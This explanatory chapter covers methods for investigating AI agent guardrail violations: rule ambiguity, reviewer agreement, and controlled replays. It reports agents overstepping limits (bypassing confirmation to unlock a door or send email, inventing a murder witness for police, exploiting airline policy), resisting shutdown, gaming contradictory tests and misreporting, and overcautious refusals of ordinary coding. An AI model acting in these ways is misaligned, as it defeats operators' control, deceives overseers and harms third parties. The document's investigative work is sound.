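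Public test sets can also end up in training data. XSTest has been public since 2023, so the low refusal rates of 2026 may partly result from training on its questions. The higher rates on newer sets fit that explanation, but their designers also set out to make them harder. A shop can keep its own pairs private, but if the programmer adjusts the check until it handles every pair correctly, the result is weak evidence of how the check will handle new cases. Someone should hold back a few pairs for a final test.

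A model's refusal rate can vary widely with the mix of cases. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, and every refusal cited a restriction on cyber content. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), the same model refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures.

Many pairs for a refund rule involve amounts close to the limit, while most real refunds may be far below it, so the false-positive rate in live traffic has to be estimated from a random sample of ordinary refunds. A small set of pairs leaves a lot of uncertainty even about cases like those in the set. If a check correctly passes the harmless case in all 20 pairs, its false-positive rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

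## Finding ambiguous rules by measuring disagreement

A matched pair works only if someone can decide which case should pass. If the rule is ambiguous, competent reviewers can't agree on which one should, and an investigator can measure their disagreement and use it to find the words that need rewriting.

### Four faults of wording

| Fault | Example from the refund shop | Likely response from reviewers |
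|---|---|---|
| Vague term | "Refund" may or may not include return postage | They split over cases that depend on the word |
| Gap | The rules limit refunds but don't mention store credit | They agree that the agent broke no rule, but may disagree about whether it acted properly |
| Contradiction | One rule promises same-day recall refunds, and another requires an approval that takes two days | They agree that the agent broke a rule, whatever it did |
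| Condition that makes no sense for an agent | "Get a signature from the supervisor on duty" | They split over whether the rule applies to software |

Counting disagreements alone will probably find vague terms but may miss gaps and contradictions. To find those, the investigator also has to ask reviewers whether the operator would have wanted the action and whether the agent could have complied with every rule.

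### Rules that failed in published skills

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, looked for faulty rules in skills, the same kind of add-on package that VIGIL checked. They collected all 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. They kept 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change or send something, and handled sensitive resources such as passwords or money. They then searched for specification violations, in which an ordinary request leads an agent to break the skill's own rules. They distinguish three classes:

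- The rule is ambiguous when an agent tries to apply it.
- The rule relies on a safety mechanism that the skill's code doesn't contain.
- Each step is safe, but the combination is not. For example, an agent lets an outsider edit a document and then publishes it, so the outsider can change what the public reads.

A skill for Coda, a document service, has a rule of the first class. The agent must get "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before deleting anything. A person typing commands would get a prompt and answer it, but an autonomous agent has no interactive mode. When a user asked the agent to delete a document, it decided that the clause did not apply to it and ran the command with an option that suppresses the prompt.

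Another skill, which controls household devices, had a rule to confirm with the user before unlocking a door. Its built-in confirmation could not work for an agent because it used a command-line prompt, which fails when nobody can type an answer. The script treated that failure as consent. The agent could still have asked the user in the chat. The skill also had a second command for locks that skipped all safety checks. When asked to "Unlock the front door", an agent used the second command and unlocked it immediately.

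The researchers found these cases by fuzzing, which means testing software with many varied inputs. Their tool, SEFZ, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a rule and picks out the guarded action and the step that must precede it, such as a deletion and a confirmation. Ordinary code turns this into a forbidden path, which here runs from the user's request to the deletion without a confirmation in between.
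2. A language model writes harmless requests and varies them. It may add urgency, replace "delete" with "take care of", or have the user give only half-hearted agreement, such as "I'm not stopping you".
3. An agent handles each request three times in an isolated environment, and the tool combines the three records.
4. The tool searches the combined record for the forbidden path. A near miss earns a partial score, which helps the tool choose the next variation.

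SEFZ found violations in 120 (29.9%) of the 402 skills, after an average of 11 minutes of testing per skill. In 26 skills already in use, it found previously unreported security-relevant violations. These figures come from a deliberate search for failures in risky skills, so they don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

The violations included every fault in the table. One skill required confirmation before adding a server but not before removing one. Another forbade collecting sensitive personal data, although its own sign-up process needed a name, an email address and a phone number. Five violations came from safeguards designed for a person at a keyboard, and five from rules that referred to missing scripts, tools or lists. In ten skills the safety rules came too late in the document. One of these skills described a command as destructive in its closing notes, after its quick-start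 steps had told the agent how to run it.

A separate language model had rated all the rules for clarity. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it rated every rule as well written. So one reader's opinion that a rule is clear is weak evidence that it is.

Li, Wen and colleagues assume that the agent functions correctly, so they attribute every violation to the skill. This attribution is debatable in at least one case. A skill for Google's office software required the agent to show a plan and ask for a "yes" before sending email. The agent did so and the user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had confirmed by supplying the details earlier. The researchers blame the skill for never defining confirmation. But few competent readers would take a refusal for a yes, so the rule may not be ambiguous on this point, which an investigator can test.

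### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The basic test is to give the same triggers to two or more reviewers who know the business. Each reviewer gets the text of the rule and the facts of the action, and decides whether the agent broke the rule. Reviewers don't see the guardrail's explanation or one another's answers, and they can't ask the rule's author what it was supposed to mean.

Suppose two of the shop's supervisors review 100 triggers of the approval rule:

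| | Second reviewer: broken | Second reviewer: not broken |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: broken | 35 | 15 |
| First reviewer: not broken | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 of the 100. But people who guess also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each reviewer answered "broken" half the time. By chance, both would answer "broken" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and "not broken" in another 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 100 triggers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58.

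Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. If each supervisor answers "broken" for 90 of the 100 triggers and they agree on 90 triggers overall, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. This can easily happen in a guardrail log, because most triggers of a working check may be plain violations. The investigator should therefore report the raw agreement alongside kappa.

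A single figure also doesn't show where the disagreements are. If 24 of the supervisors' 30 disagreements concern refunds that include postage, adding one sentence about postage to the rule could resolve most of them. If the disagreements are spread over all kinds of refund, the cause may be the supervisors rather than the rule.

### Unclear rules and careless reviewers

To tell an ambiguous rule from careless reviewing, the investigator can have the supervisors judge the same 100 triggers again a few weeks later, in a different order. Two people who read the rule the same way and slip equally often should disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. If each supervisor repeats 96 of their earlier answers, slips would account for about four of the 30 disagreements between them, and the other 26 or so would probably come from different readings of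 the rule.

If each supervisor repeats only 70 answers, slips could explain all the disagreement, but a careful supervisor may also waver because the rule is unclear. The investigator can distinguish the two by including some clear-cut cases, such as a 900-dollar refund with no approval. Careless supervisors will get some of these wrong, but careful ones won't, even if they waver over postage.

Having reviewers write down the words or facts that decided each case also helps. If one reviewer missed an approval in the file, the disagreement was an oversight. If both read the whole file and quote the same word to support opposite answers, the fault is in the rule's wording. With three or more reviewers, the investigator can also check whether one person disagrees with everyone else on every rule.

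Language models can act as reviewers too, and can judge thousands of cases, but several copies of one model count as a single reader.

### Twelve models and OpenAI's specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find faults in a much longer document, OpenAI's model spec, which is the company's written description of how its models should behave. They describe it as the only detailed model spec publicly available when they did the work.

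The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote user requests for which no response could fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one example, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. The whole process produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

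Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first described seven possible responses for each value in a scenario, ranging from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each real answer to the closest description. The disagreement score for a scenario x and a set of models M is

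D(x, M) = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value

If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement indicated faults in the spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each processed the whole spec, a scenario and an answer from one of OpenAI's models, then labeled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A majority vote determined whether the answer passed. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

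| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is weak evidence against the spec. When five models give very different answers, at least one is likely to break a rule, even if the rule is clear. The bottom row is stronger evidence. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so if all five fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. Among OpenAI's models, the share of scenarios in which all five failed rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

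Some of these failures came from contradictions. The spec requires models to assume users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information. For a risky question with a plausible research purpose, the judges could fault a model whether it answered or refused. Other failures came from vague terms. Two models gave opposite advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges found that both had broken the requirement to be objective.

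The judging models also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. These rates give the chance agreement for each pair, and so its kappa:

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

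The researchers report moderate agreement across all three judges, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the measure for more than two reviewers) of 0.42. They also read the judges' explanations and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because everything in it was true, while Claude failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. The spec requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission violates that requirement.

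Models can also disagree for reasons other than an ambiguous rule. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, and the researchers attribute the refusal to a separate safety classifier. Some larger models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because it used a feature called "unsafe". In both cases a model or its classifier overreacted, and rewriting the spec would not necessarily help.

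Agreement can also be misleading, because a search for disagreement misses conflicts in the spec that all the models resolve the same way. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the spec tells models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Other readers might think the models were right to put accuracy first.

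### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed some of the methods courts use to apply unclear rules. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and had five language models judge whether responses in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of the two required responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply when, for example, the user has asked about a spreadsheet.

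They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges finds that a response complies, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. Unlike kappa, entropy gives each trigger its own score, so an investigator can read the most disputed ones first. However, it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

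One remedy is to keep the rule unchanged and tell the judges how to read it. The researchers wrote 12 reading instructions based on legal practice, such as following the wording narrowly or following the rule's purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though not for every rule. Giving all the judges the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, but the instructions that helped varied by rule.

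The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept the ones that caused the least disagreement among 12 simulated readers, each following a different instruction. They tested the results on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
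| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty (shortened) | 0.265 | Not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for the chosen revisions most of them found no substantial change in meaning. This check is needed because a revision can change which responses comply. In the second example, a cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so read literally it breaks the original rule but obeys the revised one. The revision is probably closer to what the rule-maker wanted, but the method cannot establish that. Consistent judgments may still differ from the rule-maker's intent, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

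If the refund shop adopted the rule "every refund needs a supervisor's approval", agreement would be almost perfect, but every recall payment would be delayed. The shop would have replaced an ambiguous rule with a faulty one. Before adopting a new wording, the operator should therefore test it on some past triggers and confirm that it gives the intended answers.

### The airline policy

τ²-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks, one part of which concerns an airline. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings. When customers asked for a change, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, sometimes found a way to give them one. Anthropic's system card, a report published with the model, describes two routes. In one, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the date the customer wanted. In the other, it relied on two things the policy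 allowed: passengers could change cabin class, and people in higher classes could change flights. It upgraded the customer and then changed the flights, with the option of moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards. The benchmark expected a refusal, so it counted these runs as failures.

The model's defenders can argue that the policy permitted each step. An airline that sells upgrades and lets upgraded passengers change flights seems to be offering flight changes to anyone who buys an upgrade. Anthropic called the upgrade route legitimate when it launched the model.

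The system card is more critical, describing a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. It says the model's actions conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. In one run, the model reasoned that upgrading first would keep it "within policy". The model also seemed to be influenced by customers' troubles, such as a death in the family. It was therefore looking for a way around a refusal that it had identified as required by the policy.

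The routes should not all be judged the same way. A customer who upgrades and stays in the higher class pays the difference and gets what that fare includes. But if the customer upgrades, changes flights and then moves back down, they end up with a changed basic economy booking, which the policy was meant to prevent. How to judge cancelling and rebooking depends on whether "modification" covers replacing one booking with another, and on what the airline charges for cancelling.

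The workarounds stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of making a modification, which was in effect a clarification test. Anthropic advises businesses to state the outcome they want to prevent instead of listing forbidden methods. After Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the benchmark, Opus 4.5's score on the airline tasks rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Two other Claude models gained 7 and 15 points, so the rise doesn't measure how often Opus 4.5 had used a loophole.

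### The false tip to the police

In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses the incident without naming the police department and lists it among cases that had "minimal real-world impact".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details from Anthropic's report. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but according to Anthropic they "did not rule out form submissions". One page had a form for tips about a murder. Although the website contained no description of the killer, the model wrote that it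 recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

The instructions listed several forbidden actions, so a reader could reasonably infer that other actions were allowed. Tasks on web pages also tend to involve forms, since even a search box is one. Competent readers might also disagree about whether "destructive" covers a false statement to the police.

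But the gap doesn't explain why the model invented a witness, only why it treated submitting a form as allowed. A person with the same instructions could have searched the site or summarised the case, and would hardly need to be told not to make up evidence in a murder inquiry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police systems flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips. The police said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented fabricated information as a person's knowledge of a murder.

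Anthropic accepts part of both arguments. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers because, it says, people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

Both the instructions and the agent therefore need attention. A ban on submitting forms would close the gap, but it would also stop harmless searches. A rule against sending false information to real people or organisations would be closer to what Anthropic presumably wanted. Even with that rule, a model that will invent a witness would remain a concern wherever the next instructions leave something out.

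Asking reviewers about intent as well as wording separates this case from the airline's. They might disagree about what "destructive" means, but probably nobody would say that Anthropic wanted a made-up witness statement. With the airline, reviewers could agree on the meaning of every word in the policy and still disagree about whether a customer who pays for an upgrade should get a new flight, a question only the airline can answer.

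## Re-running the case with one thing changed

Reviewers may agree on what a rule means and still not know why an agent broke it. To find out, an investigator can put the agent back at the moment before the violation, change one thing and count how often it breaks the rule again. Replay is the strongest single source of evidence about a trigger because, when done carefully, it changes only what the investigator chose to change. Differences in trigger rates between agents or months can have several causes at once.

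Access to a model's internals doesn't seem to help predict what a re-run would show. In Anthropic's CHIVE project, models read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some also had tools that read the internal activity of the model under study, but none of these did better than a model with only the transcript. Replay also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, Gerson and Aditya used it to study why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games.

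### The procedure

1. Restore the run to the point just before the action that set off the guardrail, with the instructions, messages and tool results the agent had then.
2. Let the same agent continue from there many times with nothing changed, and count the violations.
3. Change one element and let the agent continue the same number of times.
4. Compare the two rates.

The second step, re-running the case unchanged, is needed because a language model can act differently each time it runs, so a violation may disappear on a second try whatever the investigator changed. Canale and Soulis (2026) include this control in *ReplayRCA*, which uses a simulated back office for an online retailer. They restore a failed run, replace one action with a correction that another model suggests, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that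 success rate from the first. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the correction and once with its original action, they credit the correction with 60 percentage points instead of 80.

Canale and Soulis can restore the simulation exactly, and they confirm that it reproduces every recorded tool result before they change anything. A real shop can't restore its earlier state, because the customer may already have the money, but it can feed the agent the recorded results and stop each continuation when the agent proposes a payment. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a shorter version, which edits only what the model can read at one decision and compares the next action. This avoids later differences that have unrelated causes, but it would miss an agent that looks up one more record and then pays.

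If the unchanged replays never produce the violation, the edited replays can't produce it less often. The restored run may lack something the agent originally saw, the provider may have updated the model, or the violation may be rare.

### What to change

| Change | What it suggests if violations mostly stop | What it suggests if they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Make the unclear instruction explicit (the clarification test) | The wording contributed | The agent disregards a clear instruction, or something else is the cause |
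| Remove text that came from an outside source | The text influenced the agent, possibly through manipulation | That text was not needed to produce the violation |
| Offer a permitted way to stop | Pressure from a task the agent couldn't finish within the rules | The agent breaks the rule even when it has an alternative |
| Put another competent model in the same place (the substitution test) | Something about the first model | The situation, or a habit that the models share |

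For the 480-dollar camera refund, the outside text might be the customer's letter claiming that a supervisor had approved the payment. The investigator should delete only that claim, because deleting the whole letter would also remove the customer's account of what happened. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents, deleting ten search results one at a time and replaying the run from that step after each deletion. The test shows which text mattered, but not whether the agent was wrong to rely on it. If the claim of approval had come from the shop's own approval system, paying would have been correct.

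### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop's instructions require approval for refunds above 200 dollars but also require the agent to settle complaints about missing parcels in a single conversation. In 20 unchanged replays, the agent pays without approval 14 times. The investigator then adds a sentence giving the approval rule priority even if the customer has to wait, and the agent pays without approval in 3 of 20 replays.

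The rate fell from 70% to 15%. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such comparisons. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 25 to 73 percentage points. A fall from 14 in 20 to 10 in 20 would have shown very little, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three.

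Even a result of 0 in 20 would not show that the problem had gone. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent has probability p of violating the rule on each run, the chance of seeing no violations in 20 runs stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. For example, an agent that wrongly pays this kind of claim one time in eight would still complete 20 runs without a violation about one time in 14.

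| Runs with no violations | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits apply only to the case that the investigator replayed. A thousand continuations of one camera complaint reveal little about what the agent does when the missing item is a wedding dress and the customer is crying, so it is better to spread the runs over several cases. Trying many edits also makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to work. If an investigator tests ten useless edits and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work, so a promising edit needs a second set of runs.

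### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. One explanation was self-preservation. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested another, that the models had conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority.

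They built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
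| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The 7% makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because any action other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure, even trying to hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference.

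While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were preparing their post, Palisade published a follow-up showing that clearer instructions reduced shutdown resistance but did not always eliminate it. Thorstad (2026) gives the rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Of the 13 models Palisade tested, the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Telling it to put shutdown above any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

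When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. But their wording had made two changes. It put shutdown first, and it told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

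Palisade attributes the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task, so the two sides disagree less about the cause than about how worrying it is. One commenter on the post argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the way people worry about, and that an explicit order merely outweighs this reasoning. Nanda replied that a model that drops a goal when told to is far less worrying than one that pursues its own goal everywhere. The replays fit both views, since a clear order would work under either.

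Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding runs and gave the agents a way to check that a request came from their operator. The agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. In earlier runs, the agents had no way to check. The table compares four of the models on Terminal-Bench 2:

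| Model | Failed to stop, with no way to check | Failed to stop, with a way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Ignoring a stop request can be the right response if the request might be a forgery. The researchers hid 32 fake requests in files and data that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. Fable 5's 23% may therefore have been mostly caution, which would look the same as resistance in a log of ignored requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the ability to check, though, because the newer set-up also named a trusted operator, listed the permitted replies and added a reminder to each request.

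A refusal to stop is harder to excuse when the agent has already confirmed that the request is genuine. This was true of 61% of the failures to stop in the real developers' sessions. In one run, Kimi confirmed a request and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its work.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding problems from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written description, so that no honest solution can pass. For example, the tests might require a function that should return 4 to return 5 instead, or to return both 4 and 5 at once. Any solution that passes must violate either the description or the ban on editing the tests, so nobody has to judge whether a violation occurred.

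On the set derived from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Stricter wording lowered pass rates much more on self-contained programming problems than on the larger SWE-bench tasks. On the self-contained problems, the strictest of four wordings cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, moving from a looser wording to a strict one cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

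The loosest prompt asked for code that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so the instructions were at fault. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and report a faulty test, but the set-up kept returning the failures and requiring new attempts. When Zhong and colleagues let the model end the task and call for a person by submitting a set phrase, GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The lack of a working way to stop therefore explains most of the two OpenAI models' remaining violations under the strict prompt.

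*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with a contradiction because the alteration had broken the test file, for instance by stopping it from compiling. An investigator who edits a trace should likewise confirm that the edit changed only what was intended.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on seven newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the description. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, leave the test file alone and pass every test. Each model made 120 attempts:

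| Model | Attempts that broke the instructions to pass | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The researchers then added a short passage giving the description priority over any test that contradicted it. None of the models cheated in 280 further attempts, and in 279 of them the agent reported the conflict. Each model made only 40 of these attempts, so any one model's true cheating rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The passage also described reporting a conflict as acceptable, which gave the agents a permitted way to stop. The experiment therefore combined two of the changes in the earlier table and can't show which of them worked.

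A rule in the prompt doesn't always help this much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Adding a rule reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0% across seven agents. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. The agents could also make progress honestly, so the remaining violations are stronger evidence of unwanted behaviour than those in ImpossibleBench, where the tasks were impossible.

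### Another agent in the same place

The substitution test comes from accident investigation. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits it to Neil Johnston, who proposed it to judge whether somebody deserves blame for an unsafe act. The investigator imagines another person with similar training and experience in the same position, seeing events as they appeared at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, blaming the individual only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

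Reason applies the substitution test only to people who did not knowingly break a safety procedure. Even if someone fails it, poor training or selection may explain the error. For people who knowingly broke a procedure, the first question in his decision tree is whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was not, the system induced the violation. Network Rail's *A Guide to Using the Fair Culture Flowchart* uses the test on Britain's railways, after questions about deliberate harm and foresight and before one about the person's history.

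Investigators can run this test on AI agents, whereas with people it is only a thought experiment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes something similar that OpenAI does before releasing a model. OpenAI takes past conversations with users, keeps the earlier messages fixed and has the new model write the next reply.

The replacement model should have the same facts as the first agent but not necessarily its conclusions. If the trace already contains the reasoning "the supervisor is slow, so I'll pay", the replacement may continue from it. Removing that passage, or starting the replay before it, makes the test fairer.

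In Ozer and Nti's experiment, five of the seven models broke the instructions, which suggests that the instructions encouraged this. But the two Claude models faced the same conflict and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts, so an honest response was possible. Replacing GPT-5.6 with only Claude Opus 5.5 would have made GPT-5.6 look solely responsible, while using only Gemini would have made the instructions look solely responsible. An investigator therefore needs to try several replacement models, preferably from different companies.

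Even a majority may be a poor standard, because Reason's test assumes that a person's colleagues are usually competent and careful, while a whole generation of models can share a bad habit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured how often models passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by exploiting the benchmark. The rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Some of the variation may reflect what each model could access during the tests. Still, an agent that behaved like its peers in mid-2026 might have been doing something no operator wanted.

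### When a plain instruction works

A successful clarification test shows that the agent responds to instructions and that clearer wording will probably reduce the violations, but not that the agent's first action was a reasonable reading of the original wording. For example, a ban on inventing evidence might well have stopped the Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, but the model had no good reason to think it was allowed to invent evidence.

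In Ozer and Nti's results, one added passage stopped all the cheating, which could mean that the agents had misunderstood what their operator wanted. But two judging models found that the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict in 454 of the 467 attempts that broke the instructions. In 159 of those attempts, the agent then either didn't mention the conflict or described its code as if it followed the description. An agent that believed the tests came first would have had no reason to hide this. Kimi fits the innocent explanation better, since it usually explained the conflict and asked for the test to be corrected.

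The researchers also told some agents that a person would review every change to a file. This did not clarify the task, but Kimi's violations fell from 57 in 60 attempts to 26 in 60, and GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%. A drop like this suggests that the agent had some idea that the reviewer would object. Other models hardly reacted, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence of innocence. These comparisons were exploratory, and the effect was not statistically significant in the researchers' preplanned analysis.

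A failed clarification test is just as easy to misread. If the agent still pays refunds without approval, the new sentence may have dropped out of its working memory or may not cover the situation. The investigator should confirm that the sentence was in the agent's input when it decided, and have somebody else read the sentence for gaps. If the sentence was there and the agent acknowledged it in its reasoning before paying, the most likely explanation is that the agent disregarded it.

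Canale and Soulis point out that a change that repairs a run may not address the earliest cause of the failure. Telling the refund agent to wait for approval might stop the payment even if the failure began with a false line in the customer's letter. The agent could then still be fooled by a letter falsely claiming that the approval has arrived. Trying both changes can reveal this. If deleting the letter's claim and clarifying the rule each stop the payments, the shop probably has two things to fix.

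### Replays that look like tests

An agent may notice that a replayed case is artificial. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, so an investigator could wrongly credit the improvement to a clearer rule.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's original shutdown test, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This share rose to 89% when the instructions said to allow a shutdown, but far fewer runs were non-compliant, so the number of non-compliant runs with such speculation fell from about 310 to about 140 per 1,000 runs. Nobody counted the speculation in compliant runs, so we can't tell whether the added instruction made it more or less common overall.

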